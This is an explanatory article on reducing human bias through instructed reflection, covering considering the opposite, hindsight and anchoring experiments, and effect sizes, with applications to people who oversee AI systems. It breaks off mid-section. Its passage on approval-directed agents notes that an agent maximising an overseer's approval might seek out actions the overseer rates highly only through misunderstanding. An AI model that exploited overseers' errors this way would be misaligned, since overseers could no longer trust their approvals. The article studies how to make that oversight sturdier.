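# Debiasing by instructed reflection: considering the opposite, the outside view and bias training

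## What debiasing by instructed reflection is and why it matters for overseeing AI

Debiasing is the deliberate reduction of systematic error in human judgment. One approach, instructed reflection, is to tell people what further thinking to do before they give a final answer, such as looking for reasons they may be wrong or comparing the case with similar past cases. Most of the evidence comes from psychology laboratories. The same instructions could help overseers, the people whose judgment or approval is used to check, train or direct an AI system.

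Suppose an engineer has to approve the changes that an AI system proposes to a company's payment software. The system proposes a fix for a fault, and she finds its explanation plausible and leans towards approving. But company rules require her to write down two reasons the fix might be wrong first. She writes that nobody has tested it on refunds, then tests it, and either finds a fault or has better grounds for approving. The rule changes how she uses the facts she has about the software without giving her new ones. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) distinguishes debiasing people from simply informing them in about the same way.

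### Bias, scatter and five common biases

A bias is a systematic departure of judgments from a stated standard. Suppose two reviewers score the same hundred AI answers, and a careful audit later establishes the score each answer deserved. The first reviewer scores every answer ten points too high. The second is also ten points off on every answer, but is too low as often as too high. Only the first reviewer is biased. Averaging cancels out scattered errors but not bias, so the second reviewer's mean score is about right, while the first reviewer's is still ten points too high.

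Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared biased judgment with misjudging distance by how sharp things look. People take a sharp outline as a sign of nearness. The rule generally works, but it makes hills look too far away on hazy days and too close on clear ones. People seldom know that they use it, and learning about it does not make a sharp hilltop look farther away. But a climber can learn to allow for clear air when planning a walk. Instructed reflection relies on the same kind of correction, made after a first impression that may itself stay unchanged.

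Anchoring happens when a number people have already considered shifts their later estimate towards it. When people are asked whether a stock index will need more or less than twelve months to reach a new high, their own estimates move closer to twelve months. Another person's opinion can also be an anchor, according to Soll and colleagues, and anchors work partly by making people more likely to recall facts that agree with them. An AI's estimate could plausibly anchor an overseer who sees it in the same way.

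Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Maule and Maule (2016) write in *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* that people who are 75% sure should be right 75% of the time. A forecaster who is 90% sure of each of a hundred forecasts but gets only seventy right is overconfident.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A manager who likes a job candidate takes "often challenges colleagues" in a reference as praise, while a manager who prefers someone else takes it as a warning. Psychologists call it biased assimilation when people rate evidence as better because it supports their view.

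Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as having been more predictable once it is known. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes a version in which analysts overestimate, after an event, how strongly they had expected it. An analyst who gave a coup a 30% chance may later remember having thought it more likely than not.

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. For example, a teacher may be sure that her colleagues mark neat handwriting generously but that she doesn't. This is a reason to make a thinking step compulsory, because people who see no bias in their own judgment have little cause to start the step themselves.

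### Four kinds of intervention

Soll and colleagues sort remedies for bias into those that change the person and those that change the environment. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) divides them into changes to people's ability, their motivation, their way of thinking, and how decisions are presented to them. Four kinds are enough for the engineer's case.

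| Intervention | What it would mean for the engineer |
|---|---|
| Warning or appeal | A notice that reviewers tend to accept fluent explanations, with a request to be fair |
| Prescribed thinking step | The rule that she write down two reasons why the fix may be wrong |
| Teaching | A course some weeks earlier on confirmation bias, with examples, practice and feedback |
| Changed task | A screen that hides the AI's explanation until she has read the code and recorded her own view |

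Instructed reflection includes both prescribed thinking steps, such as considering the opposite, and bias training. Warnings alert people to a danger without telling them what to do about it, and they have a poor record. In the eight experiments in *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978), participants were almost uniformly overconfident, even after a warning that the tasks were hard. Rewards do not reliably help either. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) cite an extensive review that found little evidence that people act more rationally when the stakes are higher, and add that a bigger incentive can make people apply the wrong method with more determination.

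Changing the task can be very effective. When British employers began enrolling staff in pensions automatically, with a right to opt out, participation averaged 92%, which Maule and Maule consider far higher than it would have been if staff had simply been asked to choose. But a default like this suits decisions where the designer already knows the right answer, which is seldom the case when an overseer decides whether to approve something. Hiding the AI's explanation from the overseer at first also changes the task, but doesn't favour any particular verdict.

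The thinking step and the course differ mainly in timing. Maule and Maule call help that arrives during a decision "just in time" and education ahead of it "just in case". The engineer sees the two-reasons rule when she needs it. After a course, she has to remember the lesson and also, as Aczel and colleagues stress, recognise that it applies to the fix in front of her. But a prompt cannot supply knowledge that she lacks. Soll and colleagues argue that correcting a faulty intuition takes attention, a rough grasp of the relevant rule and some skill in applying it. Their example is a relative's internet start-up that brings a few famous successes to mind. An investor who doesn't know how many such ventures fail could reflect for an hour and still be just as keen to invest.

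### Why one instruction may not suit every bias

In 1991 the psychologist Hal Arkes proposed that biases fall into three groups by cause and that each group needs its own remedy. Maule and Maule explain the scheme at length, as does Lee (2019) in *An indirect debiasing method*.

Strategy-based errors arise when people use a quick method where a better one exists. An engineer makes this kind of error by approving a fix because the explanation reads well, without running the tests. People use the quick method because it saves effort, so Arkes's remedy is to make it less worthwhile, for instance by having people justify their choices. Another psychologist, Richard Larrick, objected that this helps only those who already know the better method.

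Association-based errors arise when one idea calls up related ideas from memory and keeps others from coming to mind. For example, people who have just imagined an event judge it more likely than people who have not. Trying harder does little to correct these errors, because people apply the extra effort to a set of thoughts that is already one-sided. Maule and Maule report that neither incentives nor telling people about the bias works. A task that brings the missing thoughts to mind may work. The standard example is considering the opposite, which means looking for reasons why one's current answer may be wrong.

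Psychophysical errors arise because people's feelings don't change in proportion to quantities. Going from nothing to £100 feels like a bigger change than going from £1,000 to £1,100, and people respond differently to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Support for an option can therefore depend on whether it is described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Arkes's remedy is to describe the problem both ways or to change the point of comparison, though Maule and Maule call the evidence on this equivocal.

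Under this scheme, an instruction to list reasons against one's answer should help when an AI's first suggestion has made the overseer think mostly of reasons to support it. It should help much less when the overseer skims to save time, because they will rush the list too. It should also help little when the overseer's verdict depends on whether they read "95% of payments succeed" or "5% of payments fail", because the error comes from how the result is described.

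In later work, Aczel and colleagues point out that a single bias can have several interacting causes, and that "anchoring" and "framing", which researchers once thought were single effects, turned out to be labels for several distinct ones. This counts against the scheme as a catalogue of remedies, but it strengthens the prediction, because an instruction that addresses one cause of a bias will leave any others in place.

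### How to read an effect size

Studies of debiasing usually report their results as an effect size, written d or g (g includes a small correction for sample size). It is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) ÷ standard deviation

*It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) illustrates effect size with an experiment on 38 children, half of whom heard a story at nine in the morning and half at three in the afternoon. The morning group correctly answered an average of 15.2 out of 20 questions about the story, and the afternoon group 17.9. Dividing the difference of 2.7 by the standard deviation of 3.3 gives an effect size of about 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, the average afternoon child did better than 79% of the morning children.

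The typical figure for debiasing courses is lower. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, pooled results from 41 studies and found g = 0.26. By Coe's conversion, this means the average treated person does better than about 60% of untreated people, compared with 50% if the courses had no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.39, or from about 56% to 65%. If one treated and one untreated person are picked at random, the treated person has the better score about 57 times in 100 at g = 0.26, and 71 times in 100 at g = 0.8. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report effects above 0.80 for a college class.

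Coe warns against reading "small" as "not worth having", since the value of an effect depends on what it takes to get it. An instruction that takes the engineer two minutes could be worth using even if its effect is modest, provided the effect is real and holds for the judgments she actually makes.

### Less bias, no bias and better judgments

An effect size measures the difference between treated and untreated people, not how far either group is from the unbiased answer. Suppose reviewers overrate AI answers by one standard deviation. A method with an effect size of 0.26 would reduce that to 0.74 standard deviations, and one with an effect size of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.2. If the reviewers had started three standard deviations too high, even the stronger method would leave a residual bias of 2.2. A reduction can therefore be large and statistically significant while most of the bias remains.

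Accuracy is a separate matter again, because judgments also scatter. Statisticians combine the two in one formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

A hypothetical reviewer scores answers 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so her mean squared error is 100 + 25 = 125. She then starts listing objections before she scores. Her bias drops to 4 points, but some days she thinks of serious objections and other days of trivial ones, so the standard deviation of her scores rises to 11. Her mean squared error is now 16 + 121 = 137, which makes her slightly less accurate even though her bias fell by more than half.

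The figures are invented, but in practice people can learn a debiasing method without making fewer mistakes. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which debiasing training did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors, and a randomised trial in which trained mental health professionals did make fewer. Even a perfectly calibrated overseer can often be wrong, for example by being 60% sure of each verdict and right 60% of the time. Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) recommends calibration as a way to decide well despite bias, without claiming that every decision will be good.

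### Approval after reflection

Reflection also matters to AI oversight because some proposals build it into the definition of what an AI system should do. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an AI agent, Arthur, and its overseer, Hugh. Arthur has no separate goal. It estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano's follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, states the rule more formally. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". Christiano adds that formally defining V requires a formal definition of that phrase.

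He wants the reflection to be modest. In one version of the scheme, Arthur predicts what Hugh would answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Much longer reflection might change Hugh's priorities and lead him to surprising conclusions. Longer reflection should also be unnecessary, because Hugh has to judge only an action, given what Arthur knows, and not a whole possible future. If Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence.

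The distinction between bias and scatter matters here because Arthur acts on Hugh's *expected* rating, in which random errors cancel out but bias remains. If Hugh, after all his reflection, still gives confident explanations a tenth of a point too much, a confidently explained action will beat a better but less confidently explained one whenever the true gap between them is smaller than that. Christiano recognises that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. He replies partly that Arthur's internal steps could also be subject to approval, which would remove the motive to hunt for Hugh's errors. He also expects the design to fail gently, since an apathetic Hugh would get a lacklustre Arthur and people would soon notice. That is persuasive for apathy, which shows in the results, but less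 so for a bias that Hugh cannot see in himself and that the people around him may share.

Training a real system makes the problem more practical, because someone has to do the reflecting to produce the training data. Christiano has in mind fairly short interactions between people and existing AI systems, lasting a week for example, and leaves open whether they would inform the human well enough. "A few hours" or "a week" doesn't specify how Hugh should spend the time. He could argue against his first view, look up how similar proposals turned out, or reread Arthur's explanation until it seemed obvious, and each might lead him to a different rating. Whoever builds the system has to choose among these, and the choice amounts to a reflection protocol, a written specification of when the overseer reflects, what the instruction asks for and how the answer enters the final judgment.

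## How considering the opposite shifts a judgment

Psychologists call arguing against your own first view "considering the opposite". The usual evidence that it works comes from three studies, from 1980, 1984 and 2000. In the 1980 study, people wrote down reasons against their answers to quiz questions. In 1984 they imagined that a piece of research had come out the other way, and in 2000 car mechanics and dealers explained why a price might be wrong. All three teams reported less bias. It is much less clear why the judgments moved, and anyone who wants to use the method on a new kind of judgment needs to know that.

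### Listing reasons against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) investigated what causes overconfidence. In earlier studies, people who said they were certain of an answer were wrong about a fifth of the time, and were willing to bet money on their answers. People may sense quite well how sure they should be, but be bad at turning that feeling into a number. Or they may search their memory mainly for facts that support an answer once they lean towards it. If the second explanation is right, having them write down facts against their answer should help, even without feedback on their accuracy.

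In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For each question, they chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. They then did the same for ten more questions of similar difficulty, but before choosing, they listed reasons for and against each answer in a four-box table and rated the strength of every reason from 1 to 7. Vague memories and gut feelings counted as reasons. Each question took about three minutes.

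Without the table, people were 72.0% confident on average and got 62.9% of the questions right, so they were overconfident by 9.1 points. With it they were 69.7% confident and got 66.9% right, which left 2.8 points. Koriat and colleagues also computed a calibration score, for which 0 is perfect:

calibration score = average of (stated probability − share correct at that probability)²

The calibration score fell from 0.022 to 0.005, which means the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 7 (the square roots of the scores). The researchers had rarely seen calibration that good, and the volunteers reached it without any feedback, so overconfidence could not come only from being bad with numbers.

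Only 2.3 points of the 6.3-point fall in overconfidence came from lower confidence. The other 4 came from a rise in correct answers, which was not statistically significant. If that rise was due to chance, the table reduced overconfidence only from 9.1 points to 6.8.

A second experiment, with 200 people, tried to identify which part of the method produced the effect. Everyone answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For 30 more, they chose an answer, wrote down reasons and then gave the probability that it was correct. One group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each.

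| Reasons written | Overconfidence, without → with reasons | Calibration score, without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration improved by a statistically significant amount only when people were asked for a contradicting reason. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people think of supporting reasons anyway, so asking for one adds nothing. They also argued that extra effort could not explain the benefit, since the group asked for a supporting reason did extra work too.

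There is much weaker evidence that writing only a contradicting reason has a different effect from writing one supporting and one contradicting reason. In both groups, the calibration score improved by 0.006 and average confidence fell by 0.9 points, though the improvement in calibration was statistically significant in only one. Even with a contradicting reason, the drop in overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points was not significant. When another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, their calibration did not improve at all. A full survey of the reasons seems to have helped a good deal, while writing a single reason seems to have helped only a little.

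People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Eleven of the 66 people asked to contradict their answer wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis (the improvement stayed significant with them included). People who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it often gave an objection that only qualified the supporting reason, much as an engineer might write "the tests pass, although there could be more of them."

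Among the volunteers who filled in the four boxes, confidence rose with how strong they rated their first reason for the chosen answer, with a correlation of 0.66. It had no relation to the rated strength of the first reason against that answer (−0.02) or the first reason for the rejected one (0.00). Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing contradicting reasons can still improve calibration because it lowers confidence in all answers, while people use the supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surer of. If so, strong and weak objections lowered confidence by about the same amount.

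### Imagining the opposite result

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) studied how people treat evidence rather than how confident they are in an answer. They attributed several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier. They ran two experiments with 150 people in all.

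The death-penalty experiment dealt with biased assimilation. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads a study that compares neighbouring states and finds more murders in those that execute people. She reasonably objects that neighbouring states differ in many ways, but she might never have raised this objection if the study had found fewer murders. As Axt and To describe it, the researchers asked some participants to consider whether they would have thought as well or as badly of the study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. Other participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The question about opposite results reduced bias more.

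An appeal to be unbiased, like a warning, doesn't tell people what to do, which probably explains why it works less well than the question. The supporter already thinks she is being fair, because her objection is a real one. To answer the question, she has to imagine the same method producing the opposite result. If she realises that she would then have accepted a comparison of neighbouring states, she has a specific reason to raise her rating. A desire to please the researchers is a less likely explanation, because the appeal makes their wishes more obvious than the question does, so participants trying to please them should have responded more to the appeal.

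The other experiment was about how people test an impression of someone's personality. A manager who suspects that a new colleague is outgoing might ask him what he enjoys about parties. Almost anyone can think of something, so the answer will seem to confirm the suspicion even if it is wrong. A manager who considered the opposite would also ask when he prefers to be alone. Here too, asking people to consider the opposite corrected the bias better than appealing to them to be fair.

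Lord and colleagues gave some participants materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, instead of an explicit instruction. This also worked better than the appeal. People apparently don't have to decide to argue against their own view, as long as something brings the other possibility to mind. Hindsight bias follows a similar pattern. Koriat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warning people or encouraging them to work harder did not reduce the bias, but having them write a few lines on how they would have explained the event *not* happening reduced it greatly.

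Accounts of the death-penalty research often add that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. That claim comes from an earlier experiment by Lord and other colleagues, in which supporters and opponents both reported that their views had become more extreme, but the researchers asked only how people thought their views had changed. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of beliefs about violent video games, later experiments found the same self-reports, but when researchers measured the attitudes themselves, the two sides had not become more extreme and, if anything, had moved closer together. Evidence that people rate studies in a one-sided way therefore does not establish that reading the studies makes their views more extreme.

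### Two prices for one car

Anchoring was a harder test for considering the opposite, because neither prizes for accuracy nor warnings about which way the anchor would pull people had reduced it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the method on 60 car experts in Germany, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, all with more than five years' experience.

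An experimenter posing as a customer drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to each expert's workplace. He said that his girlfriend had dented it and that he wasn't sure a car that old was worth repairing, since that depended on its value. He gave its year and mileage, and the expert could inspect it. He then told half of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 5,000 marks, and told the other half about 2,800. Each expert first said whether this price was too high or too low.

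Half of the experts then gave their own estimate straight away. The rest first heard that a friend of the customer's also had doubts about the price, thinking 5,000 too high or 2,800 too low, and the customer asked them what argued against it. Only then did they give an estimate. There were 15 experts in each of the four groups, and their average estimates, in marks, were:

| | Customer suggested 5,000 | Customer suggested 2,800 | Gap |
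|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Counterarguments first | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |
| Change | −433 | +263 | −696 |

Experts who heard the customer mention a high price valued the car 1,043 marks higher than those who heard a low one, a gap of around a third of the car's value. Because they were all valuing the same car, this gap measures how much the customer's price anchored their estimates. Counterarguments lowered the estimates of the high-price group by 433 marks and raised those of the low-price group by 263. This narrowed the gap by 696 marks, or about two thirds, leaving about a third of the bias.

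Sixty people are too few to estimate these fractions precisely. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of roughly 20 to 1,370 marks, from almost no effect to the removal of all the anchoring. The remaining gap of 347 marks was only marginally significant. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports a later experiment on rating suppliers. Considering the opposite lowered cost ratings after a high anchor by about a third of a standard deviation, but had no significant effect on service ratings.

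A smaller gap also doesn't mean that the estimates were more accurate. Before the experiment, an independent expert had judged that the owner could sell the car to a dealer for 3,300 marks and that buying it from a dealer would cost 4,500. Experts who heard the high price and gave no counterarguments estimated 3,563 marks on average, which is within that range. Those who gave counterarguments averaged 3,130, which is below it. Among experts who heard the low price, counterarguments brought the average closer to the range. Across both prices, the average hardly changed, from 3,042 marks without counterarguments to 2,957 with them. One person's valuation is a weak standard, but judged against it, the experts undervalued the car on average, and arguing against the customer's price didn't correct this.

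Politeness doesn't fully explain the result, though Mussweiler and colleagues worried that it might. A mechanic may be reluctant to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, and asking the mechanic what is wrong with the price makes it easier to say so. But counterarguments also raised the low estimates, and valuing a car *above* the customer's own figure wouldn't offend him. The friend's remark is a bigger problem, because it was a second opinion as well as a cue to think of reasons, and some of the experts may have given that opinion weight.

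### Three explanations

Mussweiler and colleagues designed the car study around the theory of selective accessibility, which holds that people who compare something with an anchor first test whether the anchor could be right, and so recall facts that fit it. People asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks think of a Mercedes or a BMW. Those cars are still fresh in their minds when they make their own estimate, which comes out too high. Counterarguments make the contrary facts just as easy to recall. The theory predicts that the shift will depend on what people come up with, and that more arguments will generally shift an estimate further.

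The car study supports this only weakly. Among experts who heard the high price and argued against it, those who gave more arguments tended to give lower estimates, but the correlation (−0.39 in a group of 15) was not statistically significant. Among those who heard the low price, more arguments should have gone with higher estimates, but the correlation was −0.23, which is in the wrong direction and could easily be chance. The researchers point out that this group gave fewer arguments, averaging 1.33 each against 2.67 for the high price, probably because 2,800 marks seemed reasonable to them.

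In one of two rival accounts that Axt and To describe, people considering two possibilities split the difference. A mechanic who was going to value a car at 3,600 marks, and now sees that it might be worth only 2,600, settles on 3,100. On this account, the size of the shift should depend on how far the other possibility is from the original judgment, and hardly at all on the number of reasons for it. A believable alternative given without reasons might shift the judgment just as much.

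In the other account, thinking about the opposite makes people less certain, so they move towards the middle of the scale. If so, extreme answers should move most, answers already in the middle should stay there, and the content of the reasons should matter little. The quiz results of Koriat and colleagues fit this rather well. With two possible answers, the middle is 50%, and people who had filled in the four boxes said 50% more often and 100% less often, with little change in between. The correlations showed that the strength of their objections made no difference. This account is harder to apply to the price of a used car, which has no obvious middle.

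Axt and To add a variant in which people judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it. If so, the number of reasons an instruction asks for would matter. In an experiment they describe, participants saw data showing no link between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter. Those who had to explain two possible relationships read the data more accurately than those who explained one. In a follow-up, explaining a second relationship helped only if it was believable. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which merely mentioning another possibility is enough to shift a judgment.

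Selective accessibility has since lost much of its support. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a test that should detect the theory's mechanism, taken from an earlier anchoring study, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*. They ran a fifth using a different method. None of the five produced evidence for the mechanism. Harris and colleagues also doubt the reasoning behind some of the older tests, which weakens the earlier successes but also makes failures on the same tests less damaging to the theory.

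Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, go further and call selective accessibility falsified. Their own experiments tested the main competing explanation of anchoring, that people start at the anchor, move away from it step by step and stop too soon. If so, people in a hurry should stop closer to the anchor, but time limits did not strengthen anchoring in four studies with 898 people. The test had its own weaknesses, because participants with a time limit in the first study did not report feeling more rushed than the others, and two of the four studies found no anchoring. One of these researchers, reviewing another manuscript on PREreview (2026), regards both theories as wrong but notes that a classic demonstration of anchoring replicated.

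Anchoring is real, but nobody has a well-supported explanation of it. Although the experts' estimates did move as the table shows, we no longer have a basis for predicting results in new cases. For example, selective accessibility would have implied that more counterarguments could have removed the last third of the gap, but there is now little reason to expect that.

### A push in the direction of the reasons

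In the car study, every argument opposed the anchor. In their second study, Mussweiler and colleagues varied the anchor and the direction of the arguments separately. They recruited 31 students in a university cafeteria and asked them how likely it was that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election, and that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Before each estimate, the students said whether the probability was above or below either 20% or 80%, numbers they believed something like a wheel of fortune had picked. One group then listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it would not, and a third listed none.

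The table gives the average estimates in standard deviations above or below the mean for each question:

| Anchor | No arguments | Arguments that it would happen | Arguments that it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.37 | +0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.12 | −0.67 |
| Gap | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

Arguments that the event would happen raised the estimates by about half a standard deviation after either anchor. Arguments that it would not happen lowered them after either anchor. The arguments did not significantly change the gap between the two anchors. Mussweiler and colleagues concluded that the two influences add up:

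estimate = estimate without any influence + pull of the anchor + push of the arguments

The gap in the car study could therefore have shrunk by two thirds even if the anchor's effect had not weakened, because the researchers always prompted arguments against the anchor. In the student data, the gap even reversed when students argued against the anchor. Those who saw 80% and argued that the event would not happen ended at −0.26, below the +0.12 of those who saw 20% and argued that it would. With about ten students in each group, this could be chance, and a study so small could also have missed a real change in the gap.

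The results also count against the idea that people simply retreat to the middle, because arguments for and against moved estimates in opposite directions from the same starting point. Splitting the difference is still a possible explanation, since a student who has just argued that Kohl will win may average that possibility with an earlier guess. These results are harder to reconcile with the quiz study, where supporting reasons had no effect. Koriat and colleagues asked for only one reason, which people probably already had in mind, whereas having to give three may have made the students think of something new.

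If counterarguments shift judgments by themselves, considering the opposite changes unbiased estimates as well as biased ones. Listing reasons why a price of 5,000 marks is too high would lower an estimate whether or not that price had raised it. Suppose two mechanics value a car that is worth 3,100 marks. One is swayed by the customer's price and would say 3,500, while the other ignores it and would say 3,100. If counterarguments lower each estimate by 400 marks, the first mechanic gets the value right and the second is now 400 marks too low, so the average error stays at 200 marks. With these invented figures, the instruction reduces the average error only if more than half of the mechanics were swayed.

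Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a footnote that considering the opposite can spoil an accurate judgment if the judge is correcting for an influence that does not exist. In the main text they count it as an advantage that people need not know the direction or size of the distortion, as they would if they tried to adjust their estimate deliberately. But someone has to know the direction. In the car study, the researchers knew it because they had set one anchor above the independent expert's prices and one below, and they used an imaginary friend to tell the experts which way to argue. Nobody has to know the size of the distortion, so nothing ensures that the correction matches it.

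The question used by Lord and colleagues is a little safer in this respect because readers compare their rating of a study with the rating they would have given it if the result had been the opposite. A reader who would have given the same rating has no reason to change it. But she has to predict her reaction to a result she hasn't seen, and someone with a strong bias blind spot will probably predict that she would have been just as fair.

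The engineer with the two-reasons rule faces the same difficulty. The rule will make her more doubtful of both sound and faulty fixes, and if most of the AI's fixes are sound, she may reject more good ones than bad. But unlike the people in the quiz experiments, who had only their memories to go on, she can test an objection and drop it if it is unfounded.

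## When considering the opposite fails or backfires

The engineer's company asks her for two reasons why the AI's fix might be wrong. A more cautious company might ask for ten, but some evidence suggests this would leave her more confident in the fix than asking for none. The method's effect also depends on which alternative people consider and which bias they start with. In a recent study, the method reduced anchoring in every comparison, but a similar test on confirmation bias found little benefit.

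### Two reasons or ten

The usual remedy for hindsight bias is to think of ways an event could have turned out differently. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) suspected that taking this advice too seriously would make people more biased. They gave students a paragraph about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders had learned to fight on plains. Some students read that the British won and others that the Gurkhas won. The researchers then asked for either two or ten thoughts about how the losing side could have won.

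The second of the two experiments had 79 students. Those who knew the outcome estimated how probable they would have thought it if they hadn't known. One group knew the outcome but listed nothing, and a control group never learned who won.

| Group | Average probability of the outcome | Hindsight bias |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48.3% | |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58.2% | 9.9 points |
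| Knew it, two thoughts | 54.3% | 6.0 points |
| Knew it, ten thoughts | 68.0% | 19.7 points |

Asking for ten thoughts doubled the bias. The first experiment, with 56 students, gave a similar result. Students who didn't know the outcome gave one side a 55% chance of winning. Students who knew that this side had lost gave it 45% when asked for two thoughts and 24% when asked for ten.

The evidence that listing two thoughts cures hindsight bias is weak. The bias after two thoughts was not significantly different from zero, but it was also not significantly smaller than the bias after no thoughts. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of two thoughts that runs from about 5 points more bias to 13 points less. The evidence that listing ten thoughts increases the bias is stronger. It added 9.8 points compared with listing none, with an interval of roughly 2 to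 18.

Listing more arguments against an outcome can make it look more inevitable. Sanna and colleagues explain this by pointing out that people who search their memories learn both what comes to mind and how hard it was to find. On a scale from 1 to 7, the typical student rated the difficulty of listing two thoughts at 3 and of listing ten at 6. A student who struggles to think of a seventh way for the Gurkhas to win may decide that there can't be many, or they would come to her more easily. She has more arguments than a student who stopped at two, but the difficulty of finding them influences her more than the arguments do.

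Schwarz and other colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, where people who recalled twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. The pattern reversed when participants could blame the difficulty on background music. In the hindsight experiment, students who found the listing harder also thought the outcome more probable, with a correlation of 0.78 across the two groups combined. Much of that correlation may reflect the difference between the group averages, because the students who listed ten thoughts found the task harder and were more biased.

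A 2003 follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, is more informative about the cause. Participants imagined a different result for either a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election and wrote down four or twelve thoughts about it. Writing twelve thoughts again felt difficult and increased the bias, except when participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. In that case, writing twelve tended to reduce the bias, though this was only a trend. Someone who attributes the difficulty to not knowing much about football has no reason to conclude that the game could have ended in only one way.

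This could mislead experts. The engineer knows the payment software well, so if she runs out of objections she is unlikely to blame her own ignorance, and may decide that the fix has few faults. Sometimes she would be right, because searching properly for an hour and finding nothing is a good reason for more confidence. But the inference is wrong if she struggles only because the form requires so many objections. Most people would struggle to list ten ways of winning a war they had read one paragraph about, whatever the odds had been. In the first experiment, students asked to list ten managed 6.7 on average.

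Considering a single alternative might be enough, but the evidence is indirect. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) had 112 online workers and 166 psychology students read about four studies, such as one on whether early television delays children's speech. Only some participants learned the results. Everyone then explained how each study could have come out differently, and rated how surprising the actual result was and how likely it was to replicate. People who knew the results showed little hindsight bias, and the researchers speculate that explaining an alternative had removed it. But because everyone explained an alternative, there was no comparison group to show how much bias there would have been otherwise. In an older experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with similar material, some hindsight bias remained after the same exercise.

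### Which alternative people consider

The instruction to consider "the opposite" works well for yes-or-no questions, but many judgments have several possible answers. If a payment fault has five possible causes and the AI's fix addresses one, it isn't obvious which of the other four is the opposite.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether considering alternatives other than the opposite would work as well. In all three experiments, they first created a bias by having participants explain how an outcome might happen, which makes people think it more likely even when they know it is hypothetical. They then tried to remove the bias by having some participants explain a second outcome.

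In the first experiment, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. The records showed no link between taking risks and success. Students who had to explain why risk-takers might do better later rated the relationship at 10.1 on a 13-point scale, where 7 meant no relationship. Those who explained why risk-takers might do worse rated it at 5.9, and those who explained nothing rated it at 8.2. Students who explained two different relationships rated it between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they explained. It made no significant difference whether the second was the opposite of the first or no relationship at all.

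The result is hard to reconcile with the theory that people average the two possibilities they explain. If they did, students who explained "worse" and "no relationship" should have ended with ratings near 7.0, and those who explained "better" and "no relationship" near 9.1. Both groups ended near 8.4. When giving reasons for their ratings, students who had explained two relationships were also about as likely to mention the third as students who had explained it. They had apparently begun to consider other possibilities without being asked.

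The records showed no relationship, though, so an accurate reader would have chosen 7 rather than 8.4. Students who had explained nothing already tended to think that risk-takers make better firefighters, presumably because of what they believed about the job. Explaining a second relationship removed the bias that the researchers had created a few minutes earlier, but it didn't correct the students' existing bias.

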